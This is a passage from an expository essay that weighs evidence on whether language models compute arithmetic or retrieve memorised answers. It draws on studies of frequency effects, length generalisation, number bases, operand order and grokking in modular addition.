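where P(answer) is how likely the answer is in text generally. If the network is certain of the answer, the last factor makes no difference. If its calculation leaves some doubt, the factor can tip the balance. Suppose that the calculation of 23 × 18 favours 414 over 400 by three to one, but that 400 is ten times as common in text. The product of the two factors is then larger for 400, and the model gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network literally multiplies these quantities, only that it behaves somewhat as if it did.

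"Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate on many tasks when the text involved was more probable. When GPT-4 decoded a simple letter cipher, its accuracy was 51 percent if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 percent if it was an unlikely string of words.

McCoy and colleagues' counting experiment is the most relevant to arithmetic because it held average size constant. The models had to count the words or letters in lists of up to 100 items. The researchers chose numbers at least twice as frequent in web text as their neighbours one or two places away, and compared accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists of the neighbouring lengths. Both groups of lists had the same average length, but the models did much better when the correct count was a common number. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84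 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with the number's size.

Each word list contained different words, so the model could not have retrieved the count from a stored entry. Frequency can therefore affect accuracy even when the model does not retrieve the particular problem. Here the effect depends on how common the answer is, whereas the gap by first operand relates to how common an input is, but problems with common operands also tend to have common answers.

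Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same inputs for two formulas, it was right 33 percent of the time when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0 percent of the time when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When they matched the two formulas' answers instead of their inputs, the scores were 44 and 0 percent. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

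GPT-4 may have memorised pairs of temperatures. To reduce the chance that such pairs could explain its answers, McCoy and colleagues ran a version with only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8 percent of the temperature equivalences in a sample of web text. Both models still did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. Part of that improvement may be unrelated to temperature, because an uninformative opening sentence also helped, though less. McCoy and colleagues could not rule out memorised pairs, but the result also fits a procedure that the models could apply more reliably in a familiar setting.

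The same paper also includes a task that requires retrieval, because nobody can work out a public figure's birthday from the name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 percent of the most frequently mentioned people and 23 percent of the least mentioned, a difference of 76 points. GPT-J's gap in multiplication is almost the same size, although the two studies grouped their items differently and the names probably varied much more in frequency than the operands did.

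McCoy and colleagues conjecture that wherever input frequency affects accuracy, the model is at least partly memorising individual cases. Input frequency had little or no effect on most of their other tasks, so the large gap in multiplication stands out. I take this as some evidence that GPT-J retrieved common products, but we can't tell how strong it is until the effect of common operands is separated from the effect of easy ones. The evidence for addition is much weaker.

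### Separating the pair from its two numbers

Only an effect of the pair itself, beyond the separate effects of its two numbers, would point to a stored entry. We can look for this effect by comparing sums in sets of four. Suppose that 24 and 7 often appear together in the training text, because a day has 24 hours and a week has 7 days, and that the other pairs below do not. The counts and accuracies are invented, but we could measure real accuracies by asking a model each sum many times, with different solved examples before it each time.

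| Sum | Times the operands occur together | Accuracy (%) if only the single numbers matter | Accuracy (%) if the pair matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 7 = 31 | 8,000 | 92 | 98 |
| 26 + 9 = 35 | 2,000 | 78 | 78 |
| 24 + 9 = 33 | 2,000 | 88 | 88 |
| 26 + 7 = 33 | 2,000 | 82 | 82 |

We add the accuracies for the first two sums and subtract those for the last two. If accuracy depends only on the individual numbers, the result is 170 − 170 = 0, even though the model does ten points better with 24 than with 26. If accuracy also depends on the pair, the result is 176 − 170 = 6 points. Each of the four numbers occurs once on each side of the subtraction, so the effects of its size, its frequency and any fault in how the network represents it cancel out. The answers add up to 66 on each side, and all four sums involve a carry.

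One set of four proves little, because 33 may be a commoner answer than 31 or 35. The grid of 100 first operands and 50 second operands contains about six million overlapping sets, and a regression can use all of its sums at once:

log-odds of a correct answer to a + b = αₐ + β_b + γ log n(a, b) + δ log n(a + b)

Here αₐ accounts for everything about the first operand, and β_b for everything about the second. n(a, b) counts how often the pair occurs, and n(a + b) counts how often the answer does. A further term could mark sums with a carry. The coefficient γ then measures the effect of the pair's frequency beyond these other terms. Log-odds are better than percentages because a model that is 98 percent accurate has little room to improve, which could hide an effect or create a false one.

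Counting how often the full equation "24 + 7 = 31" appears would be even better than counting how often the two numbers appear within five words of each other. Even a clearly positive γ would only be a correlation, since people may write some sums often because they are easy. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the training text, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns in a separate experiment on gender bias.

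### When models make almost no mistakes

GPT-J dates from 2021, and later models make so few mistakes on simple sums that there is little room for a gap in accuracy. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models add digit by digit, reports accuracy of 98.5 to 100 percent for four open models on three-digit sums without carries. If average accuracy is A percent, the gap can be at most 10 × (100 − A) points, reached when every mistake falls in the rarest tenth. That is 15 points at 98.5 percent accuracy and zero at 100 percent.

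A gap of zero would not show that a model computes, because a model that had stored every sum would also have no gap. Razeghi and colleagues found no gap when GPT-J converted decades to years after seeing eight solved examples, and its accuracy was 99.6 percent. With only two examples, its accuracy was 76.5 percent and the gap, measured by the frequency of the number and its unit, was 38.8 points. They suggest that the model had learned to put a zero on the end of the number, but acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

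Frequency effects may well persist in tasks that models have not mastered. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on the tasks from *Embers of Autoregression*. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of these tasks but showed the same qualitative patterns.

Harder sums would leave room for a difference in accuracy between common and rare operands, but longer numbers also tend to be rarer. In a study of written-out calculation, Dalton found accuracy of 97.7 to 99.6 percent on two-digit problems and lower accuracy on four- and six-digit problems. The longer equations were also much rarer in the later training data, so length and familiarity changed together. Comparing sums with and without years could separate them. Numbers like 1987 are far more common in text than numbers like 3987, but 1987 +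 2345 and 3987 + 2345 need the same carries. If a model did better on the sums with years, length could not be the reason, although a tokenizer that treats years specially might be.

Another option is to measure confidence. A model can answer every sum correctly and still assign the correct answer 95 a probability of 99.99 percent for one pair of operands and 97 percent for another. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that measures confidence for all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The software calculates the probability that the model writes a complete answer and then stops, so the probability of 2 excludes cases where the model goes on to write 20. It compares all candidate answers from 2 to 36. The manual contains no results. Studies from 2025 or 2026 that relate such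 confidence, or accuracy on harder sums, to the frequency of the operands are hard to find. A gap in confidence could have the same causes as a gap in accuracy, so researchers would still have to separate the effect of the pair from the effects of its two numbers.

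## Longer numbers, new digit symbols and reversed operands

Researchers can also change a problem so that a stored answer no longer fits it, by using longer numbers than those in training, replacing the digits with other symbols, or swapping the operands. We might expect a model with a general procedure to handle all three changes, but each one also tests something besides addition.

### Numbers longer than those in training

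For most language models, nobody outside the developer knows how long the numbers in the training sums were. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, got around this by giving T5, a pretrained language model that comes in several sizes, further training on sums they had generated. They wrote each digit together with its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They trained some models on numbers of up to 60 digits and others on numbers of up to 50, then tested all of them on numbers of about 60 digits. These are the accuracies in percent:

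| Parameters | Trained on up to 60 digits | Trained on up to 50, answer written from the left | Trained on up to 50, answer written from the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 220 million | 100.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| 770 million | 99.9 | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.4 |

Each model saw at most 12.8 million training sums, but there are about 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of 50-digit numbers, so memorising whole sums can't explain the scores even at lengths seen in training. Success at 60 digits after training on 50 also shows that the model's method of addition works for at least ten more columns than the training sums had.

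The models did much worse when they were trained on shorter numbers. The three larger models got no 20-digit sums right after training on 15 digits. After training on 30 digits, the model with 770 million parameters got between 20 and 50 percent of 60-digit sums right, whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that the models could not learn rules of addition that apply to numbers of any length.

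One of their examples suggests a narrower fault, which is losing track of position in the number. A model trained on 30 digits began a 60-digit answer with the place markers in the correct order, from 10e60 down to 10e38. It then skipped ten columns to 10e27 and continued in order to the end. A model could make this error even if it correctly added every column it wrote.

### Position encodings

Transformers usually get the order of tokens from a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. If the training numbers have at most 20 digits, the network is never trained on the signal for a sixtieth digit. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, designed an encoding for numbers to fix this. They wrote numbers with the units first and labelled each digit by its place within its number, so that units shared a label with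 units and tens with tens. During training, the labels started from a random value between 1 and 100, so a network could be trained on labels above 100 even though its numbers had at most 20 digits.

They trained small transformers from scratch on 20 million such sums, for one day on a single graphics processor. With the new labels alone, the models averaged 92.9 percent accuracy on sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1 percent when each layer also received the original input and the network reused its layers in a loop. The models could handle up to 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with two and a half times for the best earlier method.

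The new labels contain no information about what 6 + 9 is or when to carry, so the difficulty must have been at least partly in lining up the digits. But McLeish and colleagues trained a new network for each encoding, so the networks with older encodings may have learned a less general method rather than the same method with faulty alignment. The results show that a transformer can learn to add numbers of lengths it was not trained on, but not that the unsuccessful networks had learned how to add.

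Chance also has a large effect on results. McLeish and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks of the same design, differing only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to zero at 90. A single failed training run is therefore weak evidence of what a design can learn.

Newer position encodings use the same idea outside arithmetic. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace whole-number positions with randomly drawn continuous values during training, and report better results on inputs longer than any in training (*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*).

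### Lost carries and token boundaries

A model that writes its answer from left to right must produce the first digit before the others, so it has to predict carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models use only the next column to the right to do this. That is usually enough when adding two numbers, because the next column determines whether there is a carry unless its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten.

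With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3. If the column's own total ends in 7, 8 or 9, three of the ten possible final digits, the carry it receives can change the carry it passes on. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the tens add up to 9, so a model that looks only one column ahead predicts no carry into the hundreds and begins the answer with 7. But the units carry 1 into the tens, which raises the 9 to 10, and the correct answer is 808. A model with this fault fails more often as numbers get longer, even though it uses the same method for every column and does not need stored sums. The number of layers could impose a similar limit. If a network passed a carry along by one column per layer, a long enough chain of carries would require more layers than the network has.

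The way a tokenizer splits numbers also appears to affect the errors models make. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. When models misaligned the operands, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 were most often off by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Bie and colleagues attribute both patterns to tokenization. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that when the lengths of the numbers did not match and the tokenizer grouped digits from the left, the model always got the fourth digit wrong, which is where the second group of three begins. According to the paper, this error is highly suggestive of an underlying algorithm rather than fuzzy matching with similar problems from training.

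These results bear on *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve leading models on 100,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴, a 20-digit number. The models scored between 73.8 and 99.8 percent on ordinary digits. Yan and colleagues argue that if a model applies a rule, its accuracy should stay level or fall as numbers get longer. They report that many models instead got worse at 4 to 6 digits and better again at 8 to 10, and they take this as a sign that the models use separate heuristics or memorised fragments for different lengths.

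A procedure that works on tokens could also have accuracy that rises and falls with the length of the numbers, as GPT-5's does. The paper gives accuracy at each length for only one model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and that model hardly fits the paper's description. Its accuracy falls from 99.5 percent at one digit to 79.2 percent at nine, stays near 79 percent up to 13 digits, and then mostly falls, to 51.5 percent at 19. The clearest rise is from there to 57.7 percent at 20 digits.

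### One model across 64 combinations of lengths

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model adds short and long numbers in the same way. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) studied the internals of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They divided addition into 64 classes, from one digit plus one digit to eight digits plus eight. For each class, they used activation patching on 1,000 pairs of sums, replacing the output of one attention head at a time and measuring how much this shifted the model towards the other sum's answer.

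Different attention heads mattered for problems with operands of equal length, problems with a one-digit operand, and all other problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model changes its method when the operand lengths change, and that this may be why it generalises badly. They also suggest, but did not test, that the model memorises one-digit sums and reuses the same heads for longer ones.

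Their conclusion depends on attention heads doing the arithmetic. They left the MLP layers alone because they regarded these layers as mainly a store of facts. But in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention heads mostly moved the operands to the right position, and MLP layers raised the answer's score. When the numbers' lengths change, the digits are in different positions, so the model may need different heads to fetch them even if the later addition is the same.

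### Replacing the digits with symbols

Yan and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with ten letters. In one of their mappings, 0 to 9 become u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so that

dcce + dae = adaa

stands for 1996 + 126 = 2122. From the right, e + e is da (6 + 6 = 12), so we write a and carry d. Next, c + a + d is also da (9 + 2 + 1 = 12), so we again write a and carry d. Then c + d + d is dd (9 + 1 + 1 = 11), and finally d + d is a.

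The prompt listed the sums of all 55 pairs of letters, but not which digit each letter stood for. It also included instructions for carrying, two worked examples and a request for written steps. The prompt for ordinary digits also included a request to think step by step, so neither test measures what happens in a single forward pass.

The published abstract gives a maximum of 7.5 percent accuracy with symbols. That is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the paper's own tables contain higher ones:

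| Model | Ordinary digits (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |

The drop is large even with the higher scores, and Yan and colleagues infer that the models match patterns of familiar digits instead of applying an abstract rule. But most of the test numbers were long, which gave the models many chances to misread an unfamiliar symbol. A model that handled each column correctly 85 percent of the time would get 61 percent of three-column sums right but only 4 percent of twenty-column sums. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 0.6 percent on symbols overall, but on sums of one to three digits it scored 29 percent in one of the paper's tables and 55 percent in another, so it could often carry out the procedure when the sums were short.

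In another experiment in the same study, Yan and colleagues gave the ten ordinary digits new meanings, for instance by exchanging 0 and 1. The small Qwen2.5 model then got 1.3 percent of the shortest sums right, compared with 55.4 percent when letters stood for the digits. Both versions required the same column additions and carries, so the difference must come from the symbols. A 1 that means 0 conflicts with what the model has learned about 1, whereas a letter has no established value as a digit.

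Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, gave a similarly one-sided result. After training on ordinary sums, the small Qwen2.5 model got 97.2 percent of them right but none of the symbolic sums. After training on symbolic sums, it got 30.7 percent of them right but none of the ordinary ones. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to add, since it had got 83 percent of ordinary sums right before fine-tuning. More likely, it kept answering in letters. Symbol replacement is therefore a good test of whether a model can transfer its skill to a new notation, but a poor test of whether it computes or retrieves sums in the old one. Researchers have more control over what is new to a model when they train it themselves, for example without the digit zero.

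### Addition in other number bases

Using a different number base keeps most of the digits but changes when to carry. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. For 36 + 58 in base 9, the units come to fourteen, which is one nine plus five, so we write 5 and carry 1. With the carry, the next column comes to nine, which we write as 10, so the answer is 105. In base 10, the same digits give 94.

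In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also asked it for the whole number after a given one, to check that it had understood the base.

| Base | Answer only (%) | With written steps (%) | Steps and 16 solved examples (%) | Next whole number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
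| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The scores do not obviously follow the difficulty of the bases. GPT-4 did far worse in base 9 than in base 8, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Wu and colleagues point out that bases 8 and 16 are more common, and describe the result as similar to memorisation. We would also expect this result if training had merely given the model more practice in those bases, as with the familiar and unfamiliar formulas in *Embers of Autoregression*.

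The results with solved examples are harder to explain by retrieval. The 16 two-digit examples contained 32 column additions, but base 9 has 81 ordered pairs of digits, so most test sums must have had at least one column that no example contained. GPT-4 still got 88.4 percent of the test sums right, so it probably adapted something more general to the new base. However, it wrote out its steps, so it could have recalled the base-10 sum of each column and then converted it.

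Wu and colleagues also compared sums of different lengths, and took the slower decline in accuracy in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell from 98.2 percent on two-digit sums to 83.4 percent on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 38.6 to 14.6 percent in base 9. The slower decline need not come from stored answers, because a procedure that makes fewer mistakes per column also loses less accuracy with each extra column. If GPT-4 got each column right 62 percent of the time in base 9, it would get 38 percent of two-digit sums and 15 percent of four-digit sums right. These figures are close to the actual scores, although GPT-4 did better on three-digit sums than this calculation predicts.

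To study addition in rare bases, Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained T5 model with 220 million parameters on 1,000 example sums and tested it on numbers up to the size of a 15-digit decimal number. It reached 99.9 percent accuracy in bases 2 and 3, 99.3 percent in base 10 and 97.6 percent in base 19. Networks of the same design without pretraining scored zero in every base after training on the same 1,000 examples. Web text can contain few sums in base 19, so pretraining must have provided something other than stored answers. That may have been skill at copying symbols and keeping them in order rather than arithmetic, since 1,000 sums contain several thousand column additions, enough to teach the model all 361 pairs of base-19 digits.

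### Swapping the operands

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that applies the rule should answer A + B and B + A equally well. Yan and colleagues tested 50,000 pairs in both orders, asking each question ten times. They counted a violation when a model reliably got one order right but failed on the other. In their abstract, they report violations in up to 20 percent of cases, which is roughly the average for three small models that always chose their most likely next token. The highest rate was 27 percent, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

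These models also made many mistakes overall. If a model has accuracy p and its mistakes on the two orders are independent, it will get A + B right and B + A wrong for a fraction p × (1 − p) of pairs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Violations expected from unrelated mistakes (%) | Violations counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 33.0 | 22 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.3 | 25 | 27 |
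| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.0 | 14 | 15 |

The comparison is rough because the accuracies come from runs that sampled tokens with some randomness. If the counts also include pairs that were right only as B + A, unrelated mistakes would produce twice as many violations. Either way, the counts mostly reflect how often the models were wrong, and they would be much the same whether the models computed sums with a faulty procedure or retrieved them from a faulty memory.

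Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters provides better evidence of a real difference between the orders. For 1,771 pairs, or 3.5 percent, it was right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other, even though its tokens were chosen with some randomness. Stored sums are still an unlikely explanation, since most of the numbers were far too long for a particular pair to occur in training text.

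A procedure can depend on the order of the operands if the network uses different parts to handle the first and the second. Gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first, and Sun and colleagues found that different heads mattered depending on whether a one-digit operand came first or second. Most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested nearly always misaligned numbers as if the first were the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest that this comes from text, where people tend to write the longer number first.

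Swapping the operands would be a more informative test for short sums. A model could have stored 36 + 59 but not 59 + 36, and if it consistently failed on only one of them, the failure would be hard to explain another way. This is hard to test because current models rarely get such sums wrong. Even the small Qwen2.5 model got 99.6 percent of two-digit sums right.

### What written working changes

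Even when a model writes out its steps, it may retrieve the result of each one. Writing out steps also doesn't always improve accuracy. In the base tests, it helped GPT-4 in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered its accuracy in base 8, and it lowered PaLM-2's accuracy in ordinary base 10 from 98.7 to 82.2 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that these drops may occur because the request for steps makes a model treat an easy problem as a hard one, or because the model has memorised answers it cannot derive.

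Instructions can also lower accuracy. When Yan and colleagues added the school method and worked examples to the prompt, the small Qwen2.5 model handled carries correctly in 38 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent without them. Another language model graded its working. Yan and colleagues interpret the drop as a preference for memorised patterns over rules, but a model that had learned a different procedure might also do worse if it had to use the school method.

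Dalton tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 uses the carries it writes down. The model continued a partly written solution while its attention heads were blocked from accessing certain sentences. Dalton then checked whether the digit in the affected column changed, using only problems that the model got right without the blocking.

Hiding the sentence that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did not disrupt the answer much more than hiding a random sentence. The sentence before it often contained the same carry, so the model could still use it. When Dalton hid both sentences, the digit changed more often than when he hid a random pair. The final version of the model therefore seems to depend on the written carry, but not on any single mention of it. Hiding both sentences also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not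 be the only cause.

Dalton could not control the carry inside the network as easily. Simple classifiers could detect carries from its activations, but when he replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the complete answer expected from the change. A more elaborate method, which learned which part of the activations to swap, succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases. These failures do not show that the network doesn't use carries, because it may represent them in a form that neither method captured.

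Training also affected how useful the working was. Dalton compared three successive versions of the model. The last had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All three were more accurate when given working written by the last version. Writing out its steps raised the last version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems that it finished with both kinds of prompt.

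Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, did better on Yan and colleagues' symbolic sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.0 percent, four times the score of Gemini 2.0 Pro. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.2 percent, while Llama 3.3 of the same size scored 4.0 percent. On ordinary digits, the retrained model did slightly worse than Llama 3.3, scoring 74.2 percent against 79.6 percent. A model can therefore improve on an unfamiliar notation and get worse on the familiar one, which would be odd if both scores measured a single ability to add.

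In another test, reasoning models sometimes failed to notice that they were supposed to add. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced digits and operators with words, such as "what" for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for plus, and gave the models the full key. The sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always recognised that they had to calculate. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered the question about France instead, though o1 made this kind of mistake only when the disguised sum read as a request like this one. The mistake happens before any addition begins, so it isn't evidence of how the models add. Comparable tests of newer reasoning models are hard to find.

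## Models trained on a known list of problems

With pretrained models, we can rarely be sure that a sum was absent from the training text. Researchers who generate the training problems themselves can withhold some pairs of operands, train a network on the rest and measure its accuracy on the withheld pairs. These networks are often small enough that researchers can also examine their weights.

### From a table to a procedure

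In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and a sum of 113 or more wraps around, so 80 + 50 gives 17. Each number is one token, and the network answers in a single forward pass. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs (30 percent) and tested it on the rest.

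The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Song and Ye found the same late generalisation, or grokking, in modular division. Swapped operands can't explain the high accuracy, because only about 30 percent of the withheld pairs had their reversed version in the training set.

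Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. It does this at five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number n sits k × n steps around the circle, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn.

For example, the sum 36 + 59 is too small to wrap around. At frequency 14, the number 36 is at 36 × 14 = 504 steps, which is four full turns and 52 steps. The number 59 is at 59 × 14 = 826 steps, which is seven full turns and 35 steps. The steps left over after the full turns add up to 87. The answer, 95, is at the same place, because 95 × 14 = 1,330 steps, which is eleven full turns and 87 steps.

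The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which it gets from the token's initial vector. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 52 and 35 steps, the first identity gives (−0.969)(−0.367) − (0.248)(0.930) = 0.125, which is the cosine of 87 steps. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 if the answer equals the sum and lower otherwise.

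One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers sit very close to the right one. At frequency 14, 103 is only one step away from 95. The other frequencies separate them, as we can see by adding up the cosines with equal weight (the trained network weights the frequencies somewhat differently):

| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
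| 96 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 103 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 111 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 111, so 95 has the highest score by a wide margin. Each frequency contributes to all 12,769 sums, so this network is at the computing end of the scale.

### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether their description of the weights captured what the network relies on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, which suggests that the rest was noise.

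They also ablated parts of the MLP layer's output. Ten directions in that output carry the cosine and sine of the sum at each of the five frequencies. Removing everything except those ten directions halved the loss, while removing the ten directions themselves raised it from less than a millionth to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a lower loss, 4.73.

Nanda and colleagues used the same method to find when the change took place, removing the five frequencies at each stage of training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Up to about epoch 1,400, this loss fell along with the intact network's loss, so the network was learning its training answers without the trigonometric procedure. It then rose until about epoch 9,400, although the intact network still got the training pairs right. The network was gradually coming to depend on the procedure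 for answers it had already memorised. Accuracy on the withheld pairs jumped only after that, as the memorised solution disappeared.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the table's disappearance to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters. The procedure produces the same answers as the table with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay vanished, and accuracy on training and withheld pairs rose together.

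The same network can therefore move from a table of memorised answers to a procedure for computing them, and it can contain both for thousands of epochs. During that time, its low accuracy on withheld pairs would suggest that it had only memorised answers. Low accuracy on new problems is therefore weaker evidence against a procedure than it seems.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different methods of modular addition.

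### Multiplication and steps already seen

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about multiplication. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on products of two numbers, from one digit by one digit up to three by three and four by two. Of the roughly 1.8 million such problems, they kept 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. The list of fine-tuning problems was known, though GPT-3's pretraining text could have contained others.

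Accuracy was nearly perfect on test problems of the sizes in the training data and dropped sharply on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues continued training for 420,000 steps, or 60 epochs, to see whether the model would generalise late, as in grokking, but it did not improve on the larger problems. A second model, trained to write out long multiplication for problems of up to three digits by two, was also nearly perfect on problems of those sizes and failed entirely on larger ones.

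The near-perfect accuracy inside the range deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Those test problems were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model can't have retrieved their products from entries stored during fine-tuning. Dziri and colleagues accept that the models do more than memorise whole problems. They claim that the models match pieces of a new problem to pieces of calculations in the training data.

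To test this, they represented each multiplication as a graph that runs from the digits through every intermediate result to the answer. For 7 × 49, the school method starts with 7 × 9 = 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34, which gives 343. The "full computation" of an intermediate result consists of the digits and steps that produce it. The full computation of 63 uses only the 7 and the 9, so it also occurs in 7 × 89. The full computation of 34 also uses the 4, so it occurs in 7 × 149 but not in 7 × 89.

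For each test problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computations in the model's working occurred in the training data. The counts were significantly higher when the model's final answer was correct. The researchers take this as a sign that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than a general ability to multiply.

But the design of the comparison seems to partly guarantee this result, because the graphs come from the model's own working. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 56, that step and everything that depends on it can't match any training example, because the training examples contain no mistakes. Wrong answers will therefore overlap less with the training data, however the model multiplies. A fairer comparison would use the graph of the correct calculation for both groups.

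Dziri and colleagues also found that when the second model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size outside its training range, 82.3 percent of its correct answers followed working with at least one error. To explain this, they suggest that pretraining text contains many multiplication problems with their answers but few with the intermediate steps. However, there are 810,000 products of this size, so stored answers could explain the result only if the text covered a good share of them. The model could also have worked out some digits of the answer without using its written steps.

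Errors adding up over more steps could explain part of the failure on larger problems, and the paper proves that this effect occurs when errors are independent. But accuracy fell too abruptly at the edge of the training range for this to be the full explanation.

### Mappings from a few digits to one

Some digits of a product are much easier to get right than others. In 36 × 59 = 2,124, the last digit depends only on the 6 and the 9, because 6 × 9 ends in 4. The first digit depends mostly on the 3 and the 5, which place the product between 1,500 and 2,301. The tens digit depends on all four digits of the two factors.

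Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once we know some input digits X:

gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a standard measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains when X is known. When two five-digit numbers are multiplied, knowing the last digit of each removes all uncertainty about the last digit of the product. Knowing the first digit of each removes 79 percent of the uncertainty about the product's first digit but only 9 percent for its second. For the middle digits, no pair of input digits removes more than 1 percent.

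Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, build a theory of learning on such differences. They break arithmetic down into "subgroups", minimal mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, and measure how well each could serve as a shortcut. For example, the mapping from 6 and 9 to a final 4 would belong to a subgroup for the last digit. In their multiplication experiments, models quickly mastered the first and last digits of the answer but struggled with those in the middle. Accuracy plotted against digit position is therefore U-shaped, and the curve matches the quality of the simplest subgroups, which need the fewest input digits.

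Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn easy shortcuts first and add more complex ones later, without ever learning the algorithm of multiplication. The U shape is good evidence about the order of learning but weaker evidence about what the models finally learn, because a network that was gradually learning long multiplication would probably also master the outer digits first. The last digit requires multiplying only one pair of digits, while a middle digit requires adding several such products and the carries.

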